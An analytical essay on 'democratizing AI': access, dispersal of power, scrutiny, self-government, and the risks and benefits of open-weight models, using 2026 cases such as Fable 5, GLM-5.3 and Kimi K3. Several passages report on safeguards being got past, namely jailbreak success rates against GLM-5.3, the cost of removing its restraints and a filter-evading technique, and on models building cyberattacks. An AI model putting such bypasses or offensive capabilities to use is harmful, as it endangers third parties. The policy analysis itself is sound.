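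This was an early list. The plan OpenAI published two weeks later includes smaller hospitals, school districts and utilities, but proposes to reach them mainly through intermediaries such as security vendors, because many could not operate such models themselves. That is sensible, since a small hospital needs protection and has no particular use for the model that provides it. "Democratizing" here would mean spreading protection widely while approved organizations hold the tool. The drug-discovery tool that Seger and colleagues describe is a similar case.

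The US government used nationality as its test for access. Taken literally, that test gives access to an American criminal and denies it to a security engineer at a German hospital, so it is a poor guide to who will misuse a model. It also gives access to only some of the people who defend the same systems. OpenAI notes in its plan that many critical systems cross borders, and it intends to extend access to trusted allies.

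Automatic filters can also block defenders, because they screen the request rather than the person making it. To get Fable 5 back online, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding, which then go to a weaker model. Weeks later, intruders breached Hugging Face, the company that hosts many open models. The Next Web reports that American closed tools refused to analyse the attacker's code, so investigators used GLM-5.2, which reviewed more than 17,000 actions. The investigators were clearly defenders, but vetting could have helped them only if they had passed it before the attack.

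OpenAI alone decides who passes its checks, and its plan offers no appeal to those it turns down. The government was no more open about its reasons. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no specific details of the security concern, and officials had given Anthropic only verbal evidence. Bove reports that the Department of Defense had earlier labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Anthropic's customers had no way to check whether that dispute influenced the June order.

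Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Such a law would have to define a legitimate defender, set a deadline for decisions and give people who are refused a way to appeal. The parity argument provides none of these, because a criminal gang that fears its rivals can just as truthfully say it needs access to protect itself.

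### Dispersal of power

Supporters of dispersal may also believe that the world would be better off without powerful AI. Their argument is that, given that it exists, many people should have it. It has four premises:

1. Whoever controls powerful AI gains power over other people.
2. If only a few control it, they will abuse that power, or a government will make them.
3. Many holders can keep one another in check.
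4. The access on offer really moves control to the people who get it.

The June order is evidence for the part of premise 2 about governments. Within hours of a single letter, Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5, a model that it said hundreds of millions of people could use. R Street calls this a "kill switch". If Fable 5 had been open-weight, people who had downloaded it could have kept using it. But anyone who trusts the government's judgement will see the same episode as a reason to prefer closed models, since they can be switched off if they turn out to be dangerous.

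Premise 4 excludes much of what companies call democratization. Subscribers can use a closed model but have no control over it. As the philosopher Annette Zimmermann puts it in *How to Fight the Broligarchy by Democratizing AI* (2026), AI can be "at our fingertips" without being "in our hands". Selling more subscriptions spreads use but, if anything, gives the seller more power. The dispersal argument therefore mainly supports open-weight models. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organization, uses it this way, arguing that open research makes one company or nation less likely to dominate the technology to the detriment of ordinary people.

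Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation to train activists, applies the argument to dictatorships in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, November 2026). A dissident who plans a protest with ChatGPT or Claude sends her plans to a company. Governments can ask the company for them, and spies or dishonest employees can steal them. If she runs an open-weight model on her own computer, nobody else sees her plans. He adds that closed models generally require a credit card from a trustworthy bank, which billions of people lack, whereas nobody can stop someone from downloading an open-weight model. Activists he knows have used AI to build apps for the families of jailed dissidents and tools for communicating when the internet is down.

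The point about privacy is persuasive, but the one about payment is weaker, since OpenAI offers a free version of ChatGPT. Gladstein concedes that running models locally is still at an early stage, and that models small enough for a phone are not powerful enough to run the assistants activists need. His evidence is his own experience of activists getting more done, which doesn't show that any government has lost power as a result. He also says that one can't fight an AI-powered dictator without AI. This is the parity argument again, which can succeed even if dispersal makes the world no safer.

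Dispersing AI also gives it to people who will abuse it, including secret police, and nobody can withdraw a model once they have downloaded it. Compound Security Unlocked's *Who Guards the Model?*, a security newsletter essay, lists what someone could do with a capable open model, from spreading disinformation to running surveillance, and concludes that neither open nor closed models are "inherently democratic". Gladstein himself writes that authoritarian states, particularly China, already use AI for surveillance and censorship on an unprecedented scale.

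His best answer would be that such states don't need open models. China has its own AI industry, so an open model may help a dissident there much more than it helps the state. That seems right for China, but it is less convincing for a poor dictatorship, a militia or a violent ex-husband. Open release adds most to the power of those who had the least, including dangerous people like these, who could not build a model themselves.

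Premise 3 is more plausible for some harms than for others. Suppose a single company controls a powerful model and has a 10% chance of misusing it disastrously. If a thousand organizations have the model instead, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of doing the same, the chance that at least one of them does it is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. For a harm that any single holder can cause, such as a destructive cyberattack, spreading the model makes things much worse unless the other holders can stop the attack or repair the damage.

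Wider access has a quite different effect on harms that require one holder to be far stronger than everyone else, such as a company or government using AI to make itself impossible to remove. If a thousand holders were similarly strong, many of them would have to conspire to cause such a harm. So a person's view of dispersal will depend largely on whether they fear tyranny or sabotage more, and on how well defenders can cope with sabotage. In July 2026 many American AI companies signed a letter defending open weights, but a firm can support open models for commercial reasons without having settled either question.

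### Scrutiny

The scrutiny argument is strongest when a system is harmful. If software affects people's lives, they have a claim to know how it treats them. Its makers have an interest in a favourable answer, so someone else must be able to check. Microsoft's facial recognition program improved after Buolamwini and Gebru published their audit, and they could test the software without believing that it was good for anyone.

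The argument justifies access for a small group of examiners. The National Physical Laboratory tested the British police's facial recognition software, which the public could not use. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, to US and UK government institutes for evaluation. Anthropic has promised the US government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards.

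However, a company that chooses its examiners can choose lenient ones. General access lets people test a system without the company's invitation, as Buolamwini and Gebru did with commercially available programs. After Fable 5's return, Anthropic launched a programme in which security researchers could submit ways around its safeguards, but Anthropic reviews the submissions.

The June episode was also a failure of scrutiny. Amazon's researchers found a real gap, and Anthropic closed it within weeks. But the public never saw the grounds for the order, and it learned from Anthropic itself that federal testers considered the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Outsiders needed to examine the government's decision as well as the model.

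Sometimes people first need to know that a system exists. In *How to really democratize AI*, Zimmermann gives the example of police software from the American company Palantir. Several German states use it under names that hide its origin, such as HessenData in Hesse. She wants journalists to uncover deals like this before officials sign them.

The people most affected by a system are often not its users. *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) mentions the systems that the Dutch government has used to detect benefit fraud. A claimant can't log in to such a system, and closing the AI divide, for example with free chatbot subscriptions, would not tell her why the system had flagged her. She needs the rules, the error rates and someone independent who can test them.

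Explanations alone may not satisfy people affected by an algorithm's decision. Wielinga and Buijsman describe a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues in which an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. Explaining how it worked did not make people think it was fairer. Letting them try other divisions, discuss them and override the algorithm did make it seem fairer, even though 80% of the groups kept the original division. Wielinga and Buijsman think people value being heard, but they acknowledge that the participants may instead have discovered that the original division was the best one available. In that case, better information made the difference, and the experiment supports scrutiny more than a right to decide.

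### Self-government

The argument from self-government is that people are entitled to a share in decisions that shape the conditions of their lives. AI shapes those conditions, so people should have a say over it, including the option of rejecting it. Of the four arguments, this one assumes the least about AI's effects, since it applies whether AI systems are good or bad. But it is also the furthest from "wider access", because a country could satisfy it completely by voting to ban chatbots.

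*Position: The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) describes the right to AI as a right to shape and govern AI systems, which it regards as infrastructure like roads or schools. It ranks public involvement in four tiers, the lowest being consumers, who use AI services and perhaps fill in a survey but have no real influence over those services. By this standard, Altman's first promise, to give everyone access to AI, would secure only the lowest tier, and his second, about democratic processes, is the one that matters.

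Supporters of self-government often mix the principle with an argument about its results. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) separate the two in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*. They consider whether the people affected or experts in ethics should choose the values that developers build into AI. An instrumental justification for letting the affected people choose is that they would choose better. A non-instrumental one is that it prevents illegitimate authority or coercion. Acosta-Navas and colleagues use both, writing that democratic governance is valuable in itself and also particularly good at avoiding very bad outcomes. Evidence that the affected people choose badly would refute only the instrumental argument, because the non-instrumental one does not depend on the consequences.

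The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, raises five objections to involving more people in more decisions about AI:

1. The call for it has weak grounds, because AI creates no new need for democratic legitimation.
2. It is redundant, because it overlaps with existing governance.
3. It takes a lot of resources, which leads to injustices of its own.
4. It is morally short-sighted, and creates new oversights and moral problems.
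5. It is the wrong kind of response to the injustices that motivate it.

His alternative is to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. He is not against democracy, and he says the question is "not so much whether AI should be democratized but how".

Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, explain the reasoning behind the first objection. Participation takes money and time and may produce worse-informed decisions, so it needs a justification. Coercive power, pervasive effects on people's lives, or their involvement in a shared system of cooperation could provide one, but Himmelreich denies that AI adds any of these. A court that uses AI to help with sentencing was already coercive, and the pervasive effects come from institutions that existed before AI.

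Maas and Moreno Inglés answer Himmelreich that people in modern societies can't opt out of AI, because hospitals, banks and courts depend on it, and that this is a kind of coercion too. But people can't opt out of electricity or spreadsheets either, and few would want new democratic procedures for those. Wielinga and Buijsman give a better reply. Social media and search engines have their reach only because of their algorithms, so no older institution already had the same power. Himmelreich's general claim therefore fails for at least some important systems.

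The two sides disagree less about government systems than they appear to. Wielinga and Buijsman accept that a system does not dominate citizens if an elected government ordered it, although it could still treat some groups oppressively. They object that civil servants in Dutch municipalities adopted algorithms without a decision by any elected official. That objection supports Himmelreich's remedy at least as well as it supports a citizens' panel, because if the problem is an unaccountable office, the direct solution is to make that office accountable.

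Himmelreich's third objection is harder to answer. The people whom AI treats worst tend to have the least time and money for meetings, so open participation can amplify everyone else's voices instead. Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying participants, but admit that some of those affected, such as people too ill to work, will need others to speak for them. Maas and Moreno Inglés would involve representative groups instead of everybody. Both suggestions reduce the problem, but they also bring participation closer to ordinary representative government, as Himmelreich wanted.

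*Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) identifies eight "traps", arguments against democratizing AI that seem plausible but rest on misconceptions. The paper accepts that democratization may have real drawbacks and that people still disagree about what the phrase means, but it warns against dismissing the idea too early and on bad grounds.

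In her own essay, Zimmermann replies to the common objection that democracies decide badly because voters are open to misinformation and ignore experts. She agrees that democratic institutions are highly imperfect but says that control by company boards and technology elites is worse. That is a claim about results, and she offers no comparison to support it. But she doesn't need the claim if people have a right to decide. An adult may manage her own money even if a banker would do it better, and a supporter of self-government can argue that a public has the same right to make its own decisions.

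The other objection is that democratic control is impossible because a few firms already dominate AI and most people don't understand it. She replies that this fatalism is self-fulfilling, because power stays where it is if the public remains passive. This answers people who want democratic control and have given up on it, but not those who think voters' choices would not affect what foreign companies build.

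The comparison with an adult's money also has a limit, because her bad decisions mostly hurt her, while a public's decisions about AI can hurt people who had no vote. In June, users outside the United States lost access to Fable 5 by order of a government they had no part in electing. If one country voted to release a dangerous model for anyone to download, people everywhere else would bear the risk without having had a say.

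## Open-weight models: benefits to users and harm to others

An open-weight model can benefit some people and harm others who have no connection to them. A small company that downloads one can write software cheaply without sending its data to anyone. A criminal who downloads the same file can use it to break into the computer systems of a hospital, whose patients had no say in either download. This is third-party harm, which is harm from one person's use of a technology to people who did not choose that use. It resembles the case of the two groups of a hundred people, where every new user benefits and everyone shares the harm.

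Closed models can also harm third parties, but their developers can respond. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, lists the developers' options as monitoring for misuse, improving the safeguards, blocking users and withdrawing the model. A developer who releases the weights gives up these options permanently, because anyone can copy the files, share them and run them on a private machine that nobody monitors.

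Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, and this safeguard does stay with the file until someone trains it out. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it in GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most plainly malicious requests, even when testers used publicly known tricks to get around the refusals. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved building an attack on a piece of software and stated no bad purpose. CAISI adds that people who run the model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, so its resistance to known tricks is some evidence about casual misuse but little about determined attackers.

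The benefits of open-weight models come from the same features as the risks. AISI points out that users can host an open-weight model privately, adapt it to a particular task and rely on it not to change. Vonk (2026), a blogger, usually recommends running models at home because nobody can take them away, reprice them or quietly alter them, but recognizes in *Open weights, no brakes* that this is also true of an attacker's copy. A government therefore can't remove the risk and keep the benefit of a dependable private copy. It can only influence which models developers release, and when.

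### The case for open weights in the July 2026 letter

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a strong model whose weights it planned to release within days. The Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). On 24 July a group of companies responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft coordinated the letter, which 235 companies signed by one count (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

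The signatories' argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Open weights let startups, universities and public bodies build on advanced AI without training a model themselves or paying top prices for every task.
2. They create competition, which lowers costs and spreads the gains.
3. They give customers control over their data and keep them from depending on one supplier.
4. They also carry "real and distinct risks", since a developer can't control released weights, and modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse.
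5. But attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability.
6. Open models also let many outsiders find and fix problems, while a few closed models would be single points of failure.
7. So the government should not prohibit open weights, and should avoid "premature restrictions" on them.

The seventh step follows from the first six only if the gains in steps 1 to 3 outweigh whatever risk remains after steps 5 and 6, a premise the signatories do not state.

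| Claim in the letter | Subject | Support |
|---|---|---|
| More organizations can build on advanced models | Access | Argued, without figures |
| Rivalry lowers costs and spreads the gains | Competition | Argued, without figures |
| Customers keep their data and can change supplier | Control | Argued, and close to true by definition |
| Wider use in hospitals, farms and classrooms is good | Access | Assumed |
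| Defenders need what attackers have | Safety | Asserted |
| More outside examination makes AI safer | Safety | Argued by analogy with open-source software |
| The gains outweigh the remaining risk | Net benefit | Assumed |

The claims about access, competition and control are the most convincing, and they mostly concern users. The fourth claim in the table is the assumption that wider access is a net benefit. The signatories write that America wins by "diffusing" AI into workplaces and classrooms, but results in the school trials ranged from harm to large gains, depending on the tool and what it replaced.

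The claim about defenders is the parity argument, which works only if nobody can keep the tool from attackers. The analogy with open-source software has a different weakness. Users install a volunteer's fix for a flaw in an open-source program because they want to be safe, but someone who uses a model for theft has no reason to install a version that refuses to help. Outside examination should therefore improve open models for honest users, for instance by making them harder for others to hijack, but it can do much less about deliberate misuse.

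The conclusion in step 7 is also broader than the argument for it, which is mostly against prohibition. A government that rejects prohibition could still require tests before release, or a delay. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That rule is reasonable for a closed model, whose developer can act after the first serious incident, but with open weights the harm becomes visible only after copies have been distributed.

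Open models help the signatories sell their own products. Nvidia, AMD and Intel make the chips that run models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computing power. Replit and many others build products on models they did not train, and venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz fund such companies. Forlini suggests that open-model users could become Nvidia's main customers if big laboratories begin to make their own chips. Replit's president, Michele Catasta, told her that Chinese models could apply "some price pressure". OpenAI, a late signatory, sells closed models, but Forlini suspects it is worried about officials deciding which models companies may offer.

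These interests help explain why the argument covers users, who are the signatories' customers, in much more detail than outsiders, but they don't make it wrong. Some signatories would also suffer from third-party harm. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, is an obvious target for thieves.

### Amodei's reply

Anthropic did not sign, and on 27 July it published a response by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also thought that stopping US businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate US businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing models.

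His main worry is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States and use them for military superiority or repression. He argues that whether those models are open is irrelevant to this threat, and that the most dangerous one may be a secret model that only an army uses. His second worry is misuse in cyberattacks and biological attacks, along with models that have serious alignment problems. He thinks open-weight models may carry a higher risk of these harms because developers can't monitor or withdraw them.

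Amodei accepts the letter's claims about access and control, and its claim about competition "at least for some use cases". He does not think that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and he considers the opposite at least as likely. In his example from biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute even in the best case.

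The signatories wrote that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety and did not use the word "necessarily", so Amodei is answering a stronger claim than they made. But their weaker claim gives less support to their conclusion. If openness only might help defenders more, a government has reason to check whether it does before a release that no one can undo.

Amodei proposes that all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, go through mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Weaker models from startups and universities would be exempt. He thinks the tests would show whether open models pose extra risk, so nobody would have to decide that in advance. He also wants the United States to keep advanced chips from China and to stop large-scale distillation, which is training a model on another model's outputs.

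Tests can answer only part of that question. They can measure whether a model can break into a simulated network, but whether attackers or defenders gain more also depends on who adopts the model first and how quickly hospitals fix their software. Applying the same rules to open and closed models could also burden open developers more. A closed model may pass because its developer's filters block dangerous requests, but testers would have to assume that users will remove an open model's safeguards. The heavier burden would be fair if the risks really differ.

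Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has a clear commercial interest in these policies. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts its annualized revenue above $65 billion, and judges Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, capable of many of the coding and other tasks that produced its growth. Chip controls would slow Anthropic's Chinese rivals, rules on distillation would make it harder to copy its models, and mandatory tests could delay open competitors. Amodei responds to the charge of self-interest by noting that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, which he says was never his goal. His opposition to a ban counts in his favour, since that measure would have helped Anthropic most directly.

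### How far open models trail closed ones

AISI's July 2026 tests provide figures relevant to the disagreement about cyberattacks. AISI compared GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with closed models on two kinds of test.

The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak cryptography. A technically minded beginner could manage the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 needed ten or more years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, including Anthropic's Opus 4.6. DeepSeek's model matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

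The second test, The Last Ones, simulated an attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. DeepSeek's model did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was already behind the best when it came out.

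AISI concludes from these results that open-weight models trail by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models from January to September 2025. AISI produced both ranges, but from few models, so it is less certain that the lag has narrowed than that it exists. AISI treats the network test as the weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks. When a model gets stuck there, AISI also can't tell whether it lacks hacking skill or loses its way in a long task.

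The simulated networks also had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-run bank. On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, and a motivated attacker might. The tests covered only hacking, not biological or other risks. AISI also warned that the results did not predict whether open models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 with unusually large advances in hacking.

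Other estimates of the lag are similar. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average gap of four months in general ability since January 2026. On its separate index of cyber skills, GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). So the gap in hacking may not have kept narrowing after July, although the two organizations use different tests.

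AISI regards the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to repair their systems before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

### GLM-5.3

On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It gave selected security partners early access. Baptista and Chen, who reported the announcement, quote Gabriel Wagner of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI as saying that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

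Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the document released with the weights has a section headed "Emergent Cyber Capability", in which Z.ai says the abilities developed faster than it expected. Both accounts may be true, but Z.ai can't have been very surprised that the model gained a skill it was trained for.

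Z.ai presented the release as good for defence, writing that an open world "must also have an open shield". It said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and it offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. It acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public.

The GLM-5.3 weights appeared on 28 August. Z.ai's download page, *GLM-5.3*, lists the company's own licence, but nobody can enforce a licence against a criminal they cannot identify. Hardware is more of an obstacle, since KIberblick put the minimum at 217 GB. That is far more than an ordinary laptop has, but an organized criminal group could probably rent machines that meet it.

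A month later, Anthropic staff published their own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026). They found that the model could build complete, working attacks without human help, as could Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. Vonk gives the main figures. On ExploitBench, a test built on 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web programs, GLM-5.3 produced a full attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On 100 tasks that involved taking control of other programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had scored zero on the second test.

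One Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 look for flaws in a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of the researcher's attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

Using simple techniques, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's restraints at about $1,200. Fasano and colleagues conclude that the model's release significantly increases what malicious users can do. They accept that it can also help defenders, but don't estimate which effect is larger.

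Anthropic was testing a competitor's product, so its findings call for care, but others broadly confirm those about the model's ability. Fasano and colleagues note that CAISI had already rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the firm's best result for an openly available model.

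The release divided people who had recently agreed. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had told reporters in July that "having more models is a good thing". On 17 August he warned about open-weight models whose cyber skills are close to the best, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic's report then renewed the dispute between Amodei and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who wants the United States to develop more open models. In Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), Elizabeth Seger, now at the Tony Blair Institute, calls preventing a concentration of power the clearest argument for open models. That argument doesn't depend on how well GLM-5.3 hacks, but the potential harm from releasing the model does.

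The AI researcher Nathan Lambert made the most direct challenge to Anthropic's alarm. In early October he argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview, that its weights had been public for over a month, and that little had visibly changed. He thought the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April. A wave of disclosures of critical software flaws followed later that month, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it. He now expects that the industry will have to change how it maintains software, which will be expensive and laborious, and he doubts that "fine" is the right word for that.

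Lambert makes a good point that finding a software flaw is only one step in committing a crime. Epoch AI also used GLM-5.3 to make a web page that could steal files from Firefox users, but a thief would still have to get people to visit the page. Benchmarks measure only the technical part of an attack, and an attacker needs several other things to go right.

His original evidence was weak, though, because a month is a short time for attackers to adopt a new tool and for victims to notice. The October disclosures are also poor evidence for the other side, because a disclosure often means that someone found a flaw in time to fix it, and that person may have used a closed model. No one can look up which model a thief ran on a private machine, so the lack of monitoring that increases the risk from open weights also makes it hard to learn how much harm they have done.

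### Marginal risk

Two years before these models were released, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defined the marginal risk of an open model as the risk it adds beyond that of closed models or older technology. To assess it, an analyst names a threat, describes the existing risk and defences, and looks for evidence of what the open model adds. The analyst also considers how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions behind the answer. If a chatbot gives dangerous instructions that anyone can find with a search engine, its marginal risk may be close to zero. The paper found that most existing studies of misuse had skipped some of these steps and so could not establish the marginal risk.

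In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, applied the same idea in its report on open-weight models. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restricting them at the time or to rule out restrictions in the future. It recommended that the government gather evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act.

The framework is sound, but its results depend heavily on the baseline, as in UK AISI and CAISI's joint tests of Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the average number of steps that each model completed in The Last Ones. The figure of zero steps for a beginner without AI is an assumption.

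| Baseline | Steps completed at baseline | Steps Kimi K3 adds (it completed 17) |
|---|---|---|
| A beginner without AI | 0 | 17 |
| GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download | 11 | 6 |
| The best US closed models | 28.5 | None |

An opponent of the release could cite the first row and a supporter the last. The last row is misleading because the testers had switched off the closed models' filters, which an ordinary customer can't do. With the filters on, an attacker could get somewhere between 0 and 28.5 steps from those models, depending on how well the filters work. The first row is also a poor baseline, because GLM-5.2 was already available. The second row is about right for an attacker who can't get past the filters. The release may add hardly anything for a government's own hackers, who have years of experience.

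The second row also has a problem, because the baseline rises with every release. Suppose a regulator approves any model that scores no more than 8 points above the best open model. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 24% and Kimi K3 scored 32%, so Kimi K3 would pass. Three more releases with 8-point gains would also pass and take the score to 56%, about the 57% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. Scores actually rose faster than this, as Z.ai reports 54.4% for GLM-5.3.

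A baseline can also include models that are expected to be released later. Suppose an open model would enable ten serious attacks a month, and a rival is sure to release an equally good one in three months. The first release then adds 30 attacks. If no rival were coming for a year, it would add 120. Two companies can each honestly calculate that their own release adds little because the other is about to release a similar model, although the attacks would not happen if both held back. This resembles the arms race in the parity argument, and a company can't settle it by assessing only its own model.

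Benefits and risks should be measured against the same baseline. A company that plays down the risk of its model because similar ones are already available should also count only the benefits that those other models don't provide. Debates often mix baselines. The July letter measures access and competition against a world of a few closed models, which makes the gains look large. Anyone who then measures the risk against the many open models already in circulation will make it look small.

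### What the benefits are worth

Lower cost is the easiest benefit to measure. GLM-5.2 could give developers coding ability similar to that of Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 for as little as a quarter of the cost, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, which cites the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

AISI also compared costs, using the developers' advertised prices. A full run of The Last Ones cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although the cheaper runs didn't always get as far. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so its real costs may have been different. These were all hacking tasks, so the low prices benefit security teams but also help thieves harm others.

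If a fifth of the work behind Anthropic's $65 billion of annual revenue moved to open models at a quarter of the price, customers would save roughly $10 billion a year. Most of this would be a transfer from Anthropic to its customers. The net benefit would be smaller, consisting of any computing power saved plus the value of work that people could not afford to do at the old price. Someone who wants wider access mainly for the sake of distribution may welcome the transfer, but it should not count as a gain for society as a whole.

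The benefits to research are harder to value. Some safety research is possible only with the weights, and AISI does such work. Companies can study and adapt models without asking anyone. None of the sources estimates the value of this work, and a study that found a serious weakness in models could be worth more than all the savings on coding.

Some benefits also go to third parties. When somebody finds and repairs a flaw in widely used software, everyone who relies on that software is safer, including people who have never used AI. But releasing the weights isn't always necessary for this. Z.ai reported the 2,400 flaws on the day it announced that it was holding back GLM-5.3's weights, and Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 with a closed model. Open weights do help defenders whom a company would turn away or has never heard of, such as Hugging Face's investigators, who used GLM-5.2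 after closed models refused to help.

Comparing any of this with the risks requires common units. Suppose, generously, that the net benefit is $10 billion a year and that the worst plausible attack would cost $1 trillion. The expected loss would then exceed the benefit if open weights raised the yearly chance of that attack by more than one percentage point. Nobody can estimate the chance that precisely. AISI measured steps in a simulated network, and there is no accepted way to convert steps into dollars or deaths.

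Savings and risk can still be compared at the extremes. The savings clearly outweigh the risk for a model that can barely write a working program, but no saving on coding would justify releasing a model that could guide a beginner through making a pandemic virus. GLM-5.3 lies between these cases, and the evidence so far does not show whether its release did more good than harm.

### Proposals

Banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models would be a poor way to prevent harm to third parties, because lawful users would lose the benefit while criminals kept their copies. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask whether a ban on open weights could be implemented. A rule that stopped American companies from releasing their own weights would be easier to enforce, but it would not cover the strongest recent open models, which are Chinese.

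The US government was also working on a milder measure. Forlini reported in late July that officials had nearly finished a voluntary process through which companies would submit their most advanced models for review before release. A voluntary process suits companies that already cooperate, and a review is useful only if someone can act on a bad result. In August, according to Axios, the administration was apparently still considering how to regulate open models.

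Amodei's mandatory tests would close that gap for American companies. He accepts that they would have to be global to work, and thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons because they threaten it too. Z.ai's delay slightly supports his view, since a Chinese company chose to wait without any treaty. But two weeks later Z.ai released a model whose safeguards failed most of the time in Anthropic's tests, so any agreement would need to settle what happens when a model does badly.

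Technical measures might make the choice less stark. AISI recommends combining methods in training, safeguards, auditing and access, but acknowledges that no current approach guarantees safety. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and the firm AE Studio on modular training, which builds a model in separable parts. If developers could leave out a dangerous skill so that outsiders could not cheaply restore it, they could release the rest of the model with much less risk. They would have to show that $1,200 of further training doesn't bring the skill back.

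The letter's signatories ask the government to pay for shared datasets, evaluation tools, and computing power for startups and researchers. The evaluation tools would be useful to both sides of the argument.

Until something better exists, a delay is the most practical measure, and its value depends on what defenders do with the time. Anthropic's partners had nearly five months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights, while Z.ai's partners had two weeks with GLM-5.3 itself. To judge whether either period was long enough, one would need to know how many of the flaws they found had been patched on users' systems by 28 August.

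## Publicly funded computing power

The companies that signed the July 2026 letter on open weights also asked the US government to pay for computing power for startups and researchers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but studying one closely, or training a new one, takes more processors than most universities own. Publicly funded computing power fills some of that gap. Its most likely harm is that public money, or time on a public machine, goes to AI research when it would have done more good elsewhere. This is easy to miss because no one sees what the money or machine time would have achieved.

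### The compute divide

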